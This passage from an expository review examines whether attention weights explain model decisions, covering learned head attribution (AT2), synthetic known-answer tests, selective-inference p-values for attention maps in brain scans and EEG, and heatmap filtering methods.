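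A second experiment measured behaviour more directly. The models read four invented facts with filler text between them, and had to rank the right name above the other three. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With the target fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-1B in 58.5%. This is the result one would predict from attention, because OPT's attention falls less with distance (by 82% at 80 tokens, compared with 90% for LLaMA-1B). The paper, however, presents it as the opposite of what one would predict.

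The trend within each model fits the paper's conclusion better. Both models performed better as the distance grew, even though their average attention fell. But longer distances also changed the spacing between the target and the competing facts, which may have made the task easier.

OPT's probability for a target word fell by 0.094 when the experimenters replaced the prepositions in the preceding 50 tokens with line breaks, and by 0.063 when they replaced the same number of content words. Prepositions therefore help OPT predict the word, yet extra attention to function words produced no net benefit. The paper's explanation is that function words help through the information already in their vectors.

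That may be right, but a model could also depend on the attention it already gives to prepositions and gain nothing from more. Reducing that attention would test for dependence more directly than increasing it.

### Learning which heads to trust

The same constant went to every head in that experiment, although heads differ greatly in what they do. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead learns how far to rely on each head. Its method, AT2, estimates how much each part of a prompt influenced a model's response. The score for a piece of text s is

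score(s) = Σ θₕ Aₕ(s)

where Aₕ(s) is the total weight that head h gives to the tokens in s, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θₕ is a learned coefficient for that head.

The coefficients come from ablation. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers removed random parts of the text 32 times, keeping each part with a probability of one half. Each time, they measured how likely the model still was to produce its original response. They chose the coefficients that best predicted these changes. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once, and AT2 can then score new texts from their attention weights without further ablation.

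In one example, the input to Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, was a report on an American football game and a question about a player's shortest field goal. One attention head gave large weights to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of that player's field goals. Two other heads concentrated their weights on apparently unrelated words. Averaging the weights over all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

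The main evaluation tested LLaMA-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three sets of questions with source texts, using 400 examples from each dataset. One test removed the five highest-scoring pieces of text and measured how much less likely the original response became. The other removed random pieces and compared the predicted effects with the actual ones.

AT2 beat the plain average and a gradient method. It did about as well as methods that run many ablations for each new example, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did badly. It also worked on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, where the task was to find which of the model's intermediate thoughts had influenced its answer. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as coefficients learned from the task itself.

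Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores also improved the models' answers to questions that required facts from two passages among many. This filtering helped more than choosing passages by average attention or by running 32 ablations for each question.

These results are good evidence that attention weights contain usable information about influence, and that averaging all the heads can hide it. But researchers could not have learned which heads to trust from the weights alone; they had to remove text to find out. A large coefficient also doesn't prove that the head itself carries the influence, since its weights might only correlate with the effects of other heads. Ablating the head, as researchers have done in models of gene expression, would distinguish these possibilities.

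## Synthetic data: attention compared with a known answer

AT2 needed ablation because nobody knows in advance which words of a real prompt matter. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) notes that natural language also has no single correct attention pattern to compare a model with. Synthetic data avoids both problems. The experimenter invents a rule, such as "a set of digits is positive if it contains a 3", and builds examples that follow it. Only the 3s determine the label, so the experimenter can check whether the attention weights are concentrated on them.

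This directly tests whether attention falls on discriminative features. It also gives some evidence about what the decision depends on, since a model that classifies new sets accurately must be using the 3s somehow. But the model doesn't have to use every 3 or give the 3s large weights.

### Sets with known important items

*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) tested a classifier for unordered sets on handwritten digits. It showed the attention weights for an example set and concluded that attention "works as expected". In *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) trained 4,500 such models to measure how often it does. These models process each item separately, give it an attention weight, and classify the set from the weighted average. They are not transformers, but work much like the word-by-word models of 2019.

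Each set had 250 items. The items were lists of four random numbers in one series, images of digits in another, and real breast-tumour cells, described by their levels of 27 proteins, in the third. Haab and colleagues labelled the sets by three rules. Under the simplest, a set was positive if it contained at least one item of a key type, such as a 3. About half of the items in a positive set were of that type. Under the AND rule, a positive set had to contain both of two key types, such as 3s and 9s. Under the XOR rule, it had to contain exactly one of them. Training used only the label of the whole set.

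Haab and colleagues scored a model by how well its attention weights identified the important items within positive sets, measured by AUROC. For example, suppose a set of five digits has weights of 0.40 and 0.12 on its two 3s, and 0.30, 0.10 and 0.08 on the other digits. The 3 has the larger weight in five of the six pairs that combine a 3 with a different digit, so the AUROC is 0.83.

For each of the nine combinations of data and rule, they chose the five model configurations with the best validation accuracy, as a researcher who didn't know the answer would have to do. They then trained each configuration 100 times with different seeds. They counted an attention map as poor if its AUROC was 0.65 or lower. The last two columns of the table give the results of averaging, described below.

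| Data | Rule | Mean AUROC of attention | Poor maps, single models | Poor maps, average of 20 models with one configuration | Poor maps, average of 20 models with mixed configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | At least one | 0.75 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Numbers | AND | 0.59 | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| Numbers | XOR | 0.72 | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | At least one | 0.80 | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
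| Digits | AND | 0.69 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits | XOR | 0.84 | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | At least one | 0.76 | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | AND | 0.75 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | XOR | 0.77 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |

On average, attention was clearly better than chance in every task except the AND rule with numbers, where it was only slightly better. A perfect score was not always possible. In the simplest task with numbers, the values of the two types of item overlap, with means two standard deviations apart, so by the earlier formula even an ideal ranking would have an AUROC of only about 0.92.

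### Silent failures

Haab and colleagues call a model a silent failure if it classifies well but its attention does not match the important items. These failures are hard to detect from accuracy. In the simplest task with numbers, every model from the top configurations reached 100% validation accuracy, regardless of the quality of its attention. For the digits and cells, the average rank correlation between accuracy and attention quality was between −0.03 and 0.12. It was higher for the two harder tasks with numbers (0.50 and 0.65).

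Selecting the most accurate models does not solve the problem either. Haab and colleagues took the most accurate tenth of the training runs for each configuration and compared their attention scores. For one configuration on the XOR task with digits, the best and worst scores were 0.83 apart. The worst was therefore at most 0.17, so an accurate model consistently gave less weight to the important digits than to the irrelevant ones.

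The design of the sets helps explain why this can happen. In the simplest task with numbers, irrelevant items have an average of 0 and key items an average of 1. Half the items in a positive set are key items, so its numbers average about 0.5, compared with about 0 for a negative set. With 250 items per set, chance typically moves these averages by less than 0.05. A model can therefore give every item the same weight and still classify almost perfectly, so training does little to encourage informative attention.

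The poor models that Haab and colleagues plotted fit this account. They gave nearly equal weights to all but a small minority of items, which were not always important. If all the weights were equal, the heatmap would be blank and therefore harmless. But heatmaps usually show relative differences, so a reader would notice the few items that stand out and could be misled.

### Averaging attention over training runs

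To fix this, Haab and colleagues trained 20 models and averaged their attention weights for each item. When the models had mixed configurations, averaging eliminated poor maps in seven of the nine tasks.

Averaging works well when the failed models give every digit nearly the same weight. In the five-digit example, suppose a second model gives every digit 0.20. The averages are then 0.30 and 0.16 for the 3s, and 0.25, 0.15 and 0.14 for the others. The order is the same as before, so the uninformative model doesn't change the AUROC. Averaging also tends to cancel out mistakes that are unrelated across models.

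Averaging does not help when most of the models make the same mistake. This may be why 20 models with one configuration sometimes did no better than a single model, and why mixing configurations usually helped. One extreme model can also distort the average. If it puts 0.9 of its attention weight on a single irrelevant item, that item receives at least 0.045 in the average of 20 models, compared with 0.004 if the weight were spread evenly over 250 items. Haab and colleagues suggest that a majority vote might work better than an average in some cases.

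An averaged map is useful for finding which items are related to the label, such as which cells to study in a tumour. It is less useful for explaining one model's decision. If a hospital uses a model whose attention is nearly uniform, a sharp map averaged over 19 other models does not describe how that model reached its diagnosis.

### Attention patterns that carry the label

In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) point out another kind of failure, which can appear in every training run. The later layers can use the pattern of weights itself to predict the class.

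Suppose every film review ends with the same two filler tokens, A and B. Their values are 1 and −1, and all ordinary words have value 0. The query is computed from the whole review. A gets an attention weight of 0.9 if the review contains words like "brilliant", and B gets 0.9 if it contains words like "dull". The output is 0.9 for positive reviews and −0.9 for negative ones, so the final layer can classify the review by the sign alone.

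This model could be perfectly accurate, but its heatmap would highlight a meaningless token. Its decision depends on "brilliant", which affects the query but receives almost no weight. A group test would find a very large difference in attention to A between positive and negative reviews, even though A appears in every review and so cannot distinguish the classes.

Bai and colleagues showed that training can produce such a model. They computed the query from the full text of each IMDb review, but allowed attention only to the first five tokens and four added tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", which were the same in every review. If attention were spread evenly, the four added tokens would get 44% of the weight. They either added up the weighted tokens or passed them through a network that takes account of their order. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

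| Later layers | Reviews | A | B | C | D | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Positive | 68.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 68.3% |
| Sum | Negative | 0.1% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 18.5% | 93.5% |
| Order-sensitive network | Positive | 16.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 17.0% |
| Order-sensitive network | Negative | 1.3% | 20.2% | 50.4% | 13.3% | 85.2% |

The models mostly used "A" for positive reviews and the other three for negative ones. Bai and colleagues suggest that different runs learned the same pattern because the fixed vector for "A" happened to be slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the other three vectors were slightly closer to "bad". Averaging attention across these models would therefore preserve the misleading pattern.

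The experiment shows that the problem is possible, but not how common it is. The first five tokens of a review rarely reveal the verdict, so the design left the models few other ways to pass it on. The percentages also come from the training data. Still, transformers could do the same thing, because after the first layer a token's query can contain information from the whole text.

Bai and colleagues tested two remedies. One trains the later layers with random attention weights, which carry no information about the class, then freezes those layers and trains the attention. The other gives more importance during training to examples whose label is hard to guess from the attention pattern. Each example counts in proportion to

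w = P(y) / P(y | m)

where y is the label and m is the pattern of weights. Suppose the classes are equally common, but 90% of the reviews with a certain pattern are positive. The positive ones get a w of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and the negative ones get 0.5/0.1, or 5. After this adjustment, the pattern counts equally for both classes, so the later layers cannot use it to predict the label.

With the order-sensitive network, the second remedy raised the share of attention on the added tokens from 17.0% to 20.5% for positive reviews and lowered it from 85.2% to 20.8% for negative reviews, removing the large difference between the classes. Random training reduced the shares to 2.6% and 15.7%, respectively.

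Bai and colleagues also tested L2X, a method that learns to select the few words that best explain another model's answer. When L2X received that answer as an input, its selections became worse and often included words like "and". From the ten words L2X selected in each IMDb review, the other model reproduced its original answer only 48.8% of the time, compared with 89.2% when L2X did not receive the answer. Random training raised the rate from 48.8% to 97.1%, but on images of digits it lowered the rate from 94.9% to 66.3%.

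### Known-answer tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests agree that attention contains information about the important inputs, but disagree about how far one can trust it.

The most favourable result comes from TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, gave it tables in which two columns determined the label and the rest were random. The two informative columns always received the most attention as the total number of columns increased from 4 to 512. This is an easy case for attention because the random columns contain nothing useful. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* also reports a close match in a one-layer transformer trained on artificial sequences. Its predictions suddenly improved at the same time as two attention heads learned one row of the pattern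 that generated the data.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, found much less agreement in small tasks built from AND, OR and XOR rules. They worked out which inputs each answer required and added others that never mattered. In two-layer transformers that had learned the task perfectly, attention ranked at least one required input below an irrelevant one in 48% of cases, with both classes counted equally. This criterion is strict, since one irrelevant input with a high score is enough to fail it. But integrated gradients, a method based on the model's sensitivity to its inputs, failed in only 26% of cases. None of the 14 methods was reliable in every task, so the failures are not unique to attention.

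Attention is especially weak at identifying evidence against an answer. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) tested it on sets of digits whose class depended on whether they contained an 8, a 9, both or neither. The paper scored attention by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is similar to AUROC but more sensitive to false alarms among the top-ranked items. Ordinary attention scored 86.8% at finding digits that supported the correct class, while random weights scored 30.6%. When the paper also treated low attention as a sign of contrary evidence, the average score for the two kinds of evidence was 53.1%. Training a second set of weights to favour a different answer raised that average to 89.7%.

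Real data sometimes have known answers too. Chraki and colleagues compared attention with the tumour regions marked on lymph-node slides. TransMIL, a transformer, classified the slides almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.999), but its attention scored only 28.2% at locating the tumours. A simpler attention model scored 93.2% at locating them, though it classified whole slides slightly less accurately. Chraki and colleagues used attention rollout to obtain TransMIL's attention map in their digit experiments. If they also used it here, the low score may partly reflect that method.

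Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification*, tested attention on 21,744 brain CT scans with labels showing which slices contained bleeding. Three attention models located these slices with AUROCs of 0.736, 0.792 and 0.831. A fixed bell curve that ignores the image and always puts the most weight on the middle of the scan scored 0.850, because bleeding is most often visible near the middle.

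As in Haab and colleagues' sets, these models hardly needed attention to classify the scans. Bleeding extended over 12 slices on average, and a model that weighted all slices equally reached a whole-scan AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.919 to 0.925 for the attention models.

### Limits of an answer key

Most of these tests mark each input as important or irrelevant, but importance in real data is usually a matter of degree. For example, "dull" may be strong evidence of a negative review and "slow" weak evidence. If the answer key marks both as important, an attention map that ranks them correctly gets the same score as one that reverses them. An answer key based only on differences between classes would also mark a suppressor variable as irrelevant, even if the model needs it.

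Sometimes a set's label depends on which digits are absent. Under the XOR rule, a set containing 3s is positive only if it contains no 9s. Haab and colleagues reasonably counted the 3s as important, but an attention map cannot highlight the missing 9s.

Correlated features cause a more common problem. In another experiment, Hu and Ghelichi added columns that were nonlinear transformations of the two informative ones. TabPFN remained just as accurate, but it spread its attention over the new columns, and the original two did not always rank highest. This differs from the known answer, but it is not necessarily a mistake by the model, because a transformed column can contain much of the same information as the original. In real tables, where nobody knows which column came first, a high attention weight does not show whether a feature is the original cause or a good substitute.

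## Brain scans and EEG: p-values for high-attention regions

When a model highlights part of a new patient's brain scan, there is no known correct answer to compare it with. A doctor can still check whether that part really is brighter or darker than the rest of the image. However, an ordinary significance test on the average brightness inside and outside the region produces far too many false positives, because the model used the same image to select the region.

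*Statistical Test for Attention Maps in Vision Transformers* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) develops a correction and applies it to brain images. The resulting p-values are valid under stated assumptions, but they measure something narrower than whether the model relied on the region.

### Choosing a region and testing it on the same image

Suppose an image consists of 100 pixels of noise, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that a pixel's true value is 0 if the observed value is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For a pixel chosen in advance, that happens 5% of the time.

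The brightest of the 100 pixels, however, averages about 2.5. The chance that all 100 pixels stay below 1.96 is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%, so a test of the brightest pixel gives a false positive about 92% of the time, a problem statisticians call selection bias.

A second scan of the same patient would solve the problem, because its noise didn't affect the choice of pixel. In a study of many patients, an analyst can choose a region using half of them and test it on the other half. But a hospital often has only one scan of a patient, and splitting the patients leaves fewer for each step. Selective inference uses the same data for both steps and changes the distribution the analyst compares the result to.

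Suppose the brightest pixel in the noise image has a value of 2.50 and the second brightest has a value of 2.15. The analyst would have picked the first pixel only if its value was above 2.15, so the fair comparison is with other values above 2.15. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.50 with probability 0.0062 and exceeds 2.15 with probability 0.0158. The selective p-value is 0.0062/0.0158, or 0.39, compared with an ordinary p-value of 0.012. To be significant at the 5% level, the brightest pixel would have to reach about 3.16.

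Takeuchi (2026), one of the method's developers, explains on a research poster that an ordinary p-value measures how rare a finding is, while a selective p-value measures how rare it is given that an AI tool picked it out.

### The hypothesis that the test checks

Shiraishi and colleagues treat an image X as a true signal μ plus normally distributed noise:

X = μ + ε, with ε ~ N(0, Σ)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the noise varies at each pixel and how strongly it is correlated between pixels. The method assumes that the analyst knows Σ.

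They compute the attention map by rollout, adding the identity matrix to each layer's attention table to represent information that bypasses attention. They then enlarge the classification token's row to the size of the image and rescale its scores to range from 0 to 1. The attention region M contains every pixel that scores above the threshold τ = 0.6.

The rescaling always gives some pixel a score of 1, however small the differences between the original weights. The model therefore highlights something in almost every image, including healthy brains and pure noise, so it is especially useful to know when a highlighted region is no different from its surroundings.

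The null hypothesis is

H₀: the average of μ inside M = the average of μ outside M

The test statistic z is the observed difference between the two averages, divided by its standard error. If the noise at each pixel is independent and has the same standard deviation σ, the standard error is

σ√(1/m + 1/(n − m))

for a region of m pixels in an image of n. With 10 highlighted pixels out of 100 and σ = 1, it is 0.333. If the region is 2 units brighter than the rest, z is 6, and the ordinary p-value is 2 × 10⁻⁹.

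### Conditioning on the model's choice

To correct for selection, the test compares z only with values that would have led the model to highlight exactly the same region. Searching every possible image for such values is hopeless, since an image has as many dimensions as pixels. Shiraishi and colleagues reduce the search to a line of images:

X(z) = a + bz

Here a is the part of the observed image that is statistically independent of z, and b is a fixed direction. If the noise is independent with equal variance, raising z brightens every pixel in M by one amount and darkens every other pixel by another, so the differences between pixels within each group stay the same. The observed image is one point on the line traced by varying z.

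The analyst runs the transformer on images along the line and records the set 𝒵 of values at which it highlights exactly M. If the null hypothesis is true, z follows a truncated normal distribution, which is a standard normal curve with everything outside 𝒵 cut away and the remainder scaled up to a total probability of 1. The selective p-value is

p = P(|Z| > |z_obs| given that Z is in 𝒵)

where Z is a standard normal variable and z_obs is the observed value.

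The result can depend heavily on 𝒵. The table continues the example with z = 6, using invented sets.

| Values of z at which the model highlights the same region | p-value |
|---|---|
| All values (region chosen in advance) | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 3 to 6.5 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5.9 to 6.5 | 0.53 |

In the last row, the model would have highlighted slightly different pixels if the region had been slightly dimmer. Knowing that it highlighted exactly M therefore almost determines z, which leaves little information for the test. The p-value is 0.53 even though the region is 2 standard deviations brighter than everything else. A large selective p-value is thus weak evidence that a region is ordinary, because it may only mean that the boundary of the highlighted region was sensitive to small changes.

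The central theorem is that, for every α between 0 and 1,

P(p ≤ α given that the model highlighted M) = α when H₀ is true

Among all images in which the model highlights a particular region whose true average brightness equals that of the rest of the image, exactly 5% will have a p-value of 0.05 or less. Because this holds for each region separately, it also holds when the model highlights different regions in different images. The theorem doesn't require the transformer to be accurate, or even trained.

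### Searching for the truncation set

The hard part is finding 𝒵. Many earlier applications of selective inference used selection rules that can be written as linear or quadratic inequalities, such as "this pixel is brighter than that one". This is also possible for some neural networks. Takeuchi's poster describes software that tracks the selection conditions through convolution, ReLU and max-pooling layers, which are all piecewise linear. The softmax in attention is not piecewise linear, so Shiraishi and colleagues search the line point by point.

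The search adapts its step size to how close the region is to changing, because testing points at equal intervals would waste most of the effort. Suppose a pixel's attention score is 0.70 and the threshold is 0.60. If the score can change by at most 1 per unit of z, the pixel cannot leave the region within the next 0.10 units of z. While the model highlights the right region, the search can safely step forward by the smallest such distance over all pixels.

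Outside 𝒵, the search can take larger steps because at least one pixel is on the wrong side of the threshold, and the region cannot match M again until every such pixel has crossed back. If one pixel needs at least 0.02 units to cross and another needs at least 0.30, the search can skip ahead 0.30 units.

Shiraishi and colleagues restricted the adaptive search to steps between 0.0001 and 0.2 and searched from −S to S, where S = 10 + |z_obs|. If z_obs = 6, the search covers 32 units. A fixed step of 0.001 would take 32,000 runs of the model for one image. A mixed search, with steps of 0.0001 near the observed value and 0.01 elsewhere, would take about 5,200. The adaptive search could take as few as 160 if it always used the largest step, though it also has to compute how quickly each attention score changes. It was faster than both alternatives in every setting they tried.

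A second theorem limits the error from searching a finite grid. The difference between the computed p-value and the exact one is at most proportional to

ε_min + e^(−S²/2)

where ε_min is the smallest permitted step. The error therefore disappears as the steps shrink and the search covers more of the line.

This guarantee depends on knowing the maximum rate at which each attention score can change, which nobody knows for a real transformer. Shiraishi and colleagues set the limit at ten times the current rate of change for points more than 0.1 units from the observed value, and at 1 for closer points. They call these choices heuristics and acknowledge that more complex transformers might need smaller steps and more computing. The claim that the p-values are accurate therefore rests partly on empirical evidence.

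### False positives and power

To check it, they trained vision transformers to distinguish 1,000 images of pure noise from 1,000 images in which one region was brighter by 1 to 4 standard deviations. They then tested the models' attention regions on new noise images, where any significant result is a false positive. The images had 64 to 4,096 pixels, and the models had 53,200 to 12.7 million parameters. The noise was independent across pixels in some tests and correlated between neighbouring pixels in others.

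The selective test kept the false-positive rate at or below 5% in every setting. Each setting had 1,000 noise images, so a true rate of 5% would usually give an observed rate between 3.6% and 6.4%. Shiraishi and colleagues later raised the number of images to 10,000 per setting, which narrows that range to between 4.6% and 5.4%, and the test still controlled false positives.

The ordinary test and a permutation test both failed. The permutation test involved shuffling the pixels 1,000 times, running the transformer on each shuffled image, and comparing the resulting values of z with the original value. This accounts for selection, because the model chooses a new region each time. But the test requires the shuffled images to have the same kind of noise as the original, and shuffling destroys any correlation between neighbouring pixels.

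The Bonferroni correction also controlled false positives, but it made real regions much harder to detect. An image of n pixels has 2ⁿ possible regions, and the correction treats each as a separate test. For 256 pixels that is about 10⁷⁷ tests, so an ordinary z would have to be nearly 19 to be significant. In images with real bright regions, the selective test detected many more of them than Bonferroni at every signal strength.

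They also tested what happens when the assumptions about noise are wrong. Estimating the variance from the test image caused no problem in images of independent noise. When the noise was only nearly normal, a flatter distribution made the test too conservative, while skewed or heavy-tailed noise pushed the false-positive rate slightly above the intended level. With one skewed distribution, the exponentially modified normal, the test appeared to lose control of the false-positive rate.

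### Brain images with and without tumours

The medical data came from a study of lower-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour. There were 939 images with a tumour and 941 without. Shiraishi and colleagues used 100 of the tumour-free images to estimate the noise variance and 700 of each kind to train the classifier. That left 239 images with tumours and 141 without for testing.

In one example, the model highlighted a region in a brain scan without a tumour. The ordinary p-value for that region was close to 0, while the selective p-value was 0.801. In scans with tumours, both p-values were small. Only the selective test therefore distinguished the scans with tumours from the one without.

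A doctor would want this behaviour, but it is hard to interpret because even a healthy brain is not uniformly bright. Fluid, brain tissue and the dark background around the head all look different in a scan. The null hypothesis is therefore false for many regions of a healthy brain, and a test with enough power should reject it there. The p-value of 0.801 could mean that the region's brightness was unremarkable, or it could come from a narrow truncation set, as in the last row of the example.

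The opposite mistake is also possible. If a model highlighted a fluid-filled space in a healthy brain, a small p-value would correctly indicate a difference in brightness, but the difference would come from normal anatomy.

In slides presented at RIKEN AIP, a Japanese AI research centre, Takeuchi described a design that avoids some of this trouble. It applies to heatmaps from other explanation methods and compares a new patient's image with a reference image of a normal brain, so healthy anatomy would appear in both. However, the two brains would have to be closely aligned, or ordinary differences between people could look like disease.

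### Extending the test to EEG

Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2026) extended the framework to time series in *Statistical Test for Attention in Transformers for Images and Time Series*, where a high-attention region consists of time intervals instead of pixels. They report that applications to brain images and EEG recordings both support the method. They warn that high-attention regions may be "artifacts of the model's computation" and present the p-values as a way to tell these from real features.

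Assumptions about noise are harder to meet in EEG because voltages measured a few milliseconds apart tend to be similar, much like repeated recordings from one patient. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring measurements and halves with each further step. The variance of an average over a long interval is then three times what it would be for independent measurements. A test that assumed independence would give false positives about 26% of the time at the 5% level, even for an interval chosen in advance. Fixing this error requires an accurate covariance matrix, since correcting for selection does not address it.

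The result also depends on which quantity the test compares. Brain waves swing above and below zero, so a strong wave and a weak one can both average near zero voltage. Comparing average voltages could miss a large burst of activity that a neurologist would notice at once, but comparing signal power would detect it.

A p-value for one recording accounts only for noise in that patient's signal, so a significant interval may not appear in other patients with the same disorder. Learning about the disorder requires comparing groups of patients, as in the dementia study in the next section.

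### What a significant region says about the decision

Shiraishi and colleagues write in the 2024 paper that their p-values let attention be used as "reliable quantitative evidence indicators for ViT's decision-making" (ViT is short for vision transformer). The test doesn't support so strong a claim, because its null hypothesis is about the brightness of the image, not the model's decision.

For example, swapping the two labels on the trained tumour classifier's final layer makes it classify every tumour as healthy and every healthy brain as a tumour. The attention weights come from earlier layers, so the heatmap, the highlighted region, the truncation set and the p-value don't change.

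The selective p-value could be tiny even for an untrained transformer if it happened to highlight a bright tumour, because that region really is brighter than the rest of the image.

A bright ruler at the edge of an X-ray would have a small p-value because it is brighter than its surroundings, whether or not the model used it. A model could also base its decision on the texture or outline of a region that is, on average, exactly as bright as its surroundings. The null hypothesis would then be true, so the test would find no significant difference in 95% of such images, even though the decision depended on the region.

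If the assumptions hold, a small p-value rules out the possibility that the region stands out only because the model searched through noise. For tumours that are brighter than healthy tissue, this makes the region a reasonable candidate for an ablation test that replaces it with healthy-looking tissue.

Selective inference can also test hypotheses more closely related to prediction. In *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models*, Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) score each feature by how much it improves a regression model's fit to an outcome. The score, called a Shapley value, is a weighted average of the improvements from adding the feature to each possible subset of the other features. They select the highest-scoring features, then test whether each one's true contribution, relative to the other selected features, is zero.

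Rejecting that hypothesis means that the feature helps to fit the outcome, which is much closer to showing that it is discriminative. The method again assumes normal noise with a known variance, this time in the outcome. It applies to a particular kind of regression model, not to a trained transformer. It would also be impractical for images in this form, because even with only 64 patches, it would have to consider 2⁶³ (about 9 × 10¹⁸) subsets of the other patches for each patch.

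### Comparing attention with attention to noise

Chung and Laletin (2026), in *Regularizing Attention Scores with Bootstrapping*, also compute p-values for vision transformers, but they test the attention scores themselves. They generate an image of random pixels with the same average colour and colour variation as the original, then run it through the transformer to see what attention scores it produces for noise. A patch's p-value is essentially the fraction of these noise scores that exceed the patch's own score in the original image. They then set scores with high p-values to zero, which removes much of the faint clutter in a heatmap.

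They tested this by pasting a 100-by-100-pixel square of noise into photographs and measuring how much attention remained on it. Filtering reduced the average percentile rank of attention scores in the square to roughly a tenth of its original value. In one example, it fell from the 16th percentile to the 2nd.

For their main results, Chung and Laletin excluded images in which the square received unusually high attention, because they wanted it to behave like ordinary noise. This made the test easier, since a misleading heatmap would be most likely in those images, although they report similar results when they included more of them. Their cutoffs were also far looser than the usual 0.05. They removed patches with p-values above 0.3 in the main comparison and above 0.42 in the example. They chose 0.42 by looking at the p-values inside the square, but with a real scan, nobody would know where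 the noise was. They also offer an automatic cutoff that doesn't require this knowledge, and they illustrate the method on lung scans.

Another weakness of the comparison with noise is that it pools the scores from all positions in the noise image. If a model always gives one corner a large weight, that corner will have a high score in the noise image too, but that is only one of hundreds or thousands of scores. The same corner in the real image can therefore have a very small p-value. Comparing each patch with the same position in many noise images would expose this artifact, but Chung and Laletin generally used a single noise image.

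### Filtering heatmaps without p-values

Some statistical methods clean up attention maps without testing any hypothesis. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, propose a filter called RFEM. It applies rollout to each head separately, calculates the mean and standard deviation of that head's scores, and keeps only scores that satisfy

score ≥ mean + K × standard deviation

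where K is a number the analyst chooses. RFEM gives the surviving patches in each head equal weight, then adds up the heads, giving more influence to those with the largest maximum score. A second version, RFEM-Class, first multiplies the attention weights by their gradients for a chosen class, so its map can differ between classes.

The rule resembles a significance test but has no null hypothesis or error rate. If the scores in a noise image were normally distributed, a K of 1 would keep 16% of them. Ayyar and colleagues reason that rare, high scores are more likely to be informative. Attention sinks are an exception, since a patch of empty background can have the highest score in a head. Such a patch would pass the filter, and its high score would also increase that head's influence on the final map.

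Ayyar and colleagues judged the maps by their effect on predictions and their agreement with where people look. They used 284 photographs of Mexican buildings with eye-tracking data (MexCulture) and 1,000 everyday scenes in which people had pointed with a mouse (SALICON). The deletion score in the table is the model's average confidence as pixels are removed, starting with the highest-scoring ones, so lower is better. AttnLRP is a recent method that traces a prediction back through every layer of the transformer.

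| Measure | Rollout | RFEM | RFEM-Class | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human attention, MexCulture | 0.410 | 0.450 | 0.489 | 0.417 |
| Correlation with human attention, SALICON | 0.550 | 0.603 | 0.676 | 0.673 |
| Deletion score, MexCulture | 0.345 | 0.323 | 0.282 | 0.315 |
| Deletion score, SALICON | 0.324 | 0.323 | 0.321 | 0.312 |
| Seconds per image | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.090 |

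Filtering alone made the maps resemble human attention more closely on both datasets, which is evidence of plausibility. On the deletion scores, which bear on faithfulness, filtering helped modestly on the buildings and hardly at all on the everyday scenes. Adding gradients helped more on the buildings, much as it did in the earlier text experiments.

On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, Ayyar and colleagues also compared removing the most important pixels first with removing the least important first. RFEM scored 8.05, RFEM-Class 8.33 and AttnLRP 8.69. A map that always highlighted the centre of the photograph scored only 1.26, so the filtered maps contained much more information about the model's predictions than the subject's usual position provides. Unlike the selective p-values, these scores come from changing the image and measuring the model's response. But they are averages over thousands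 of images, and the filter gives no error rate for a region in a single image.

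## Medical classifiers: differences in attention between patient groups

With recordings from dozens of patients, researchers can compare attention between diagnoses instead of testing one highlighted region in one scan. Some medical papers from 2026 present a statistically significant difference between diagnoses as evidence that a model's attention is not an artifact. A dementia study and a cancer study rely mainly on such tests. In a study of walking after a stroke and a study of Alzheimer's disease, researchers also removed the inputs that received the most attention.

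### Attention to slow brain waves in Alzheimer's disease

*A Two-Stage EEG Microstate Fusion Framework for Dementia Screening* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on EEG recordings from 36 people with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia and 29 healthy controls. Its first stage separates dementia from healthy ageing, and its second separates the two dementias.

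At each instant, Jiang and colleagues measured how closely the pattern of voltages across the scalp matched each of four standard patterns, known as microstates, and used these measurements as input instead of the raw voltages. The first stage uses the matches in two frequency bands, alpha (8 to 13 Hz) and delta (0.5 to 4 Hz). Alzheimer's disease tends to shift brain activity towards slower waves such as delta. The network is a convolutional network, not a transformer, and has an attention module near the end that gives weights to moments within a ten-second stretch of recording.

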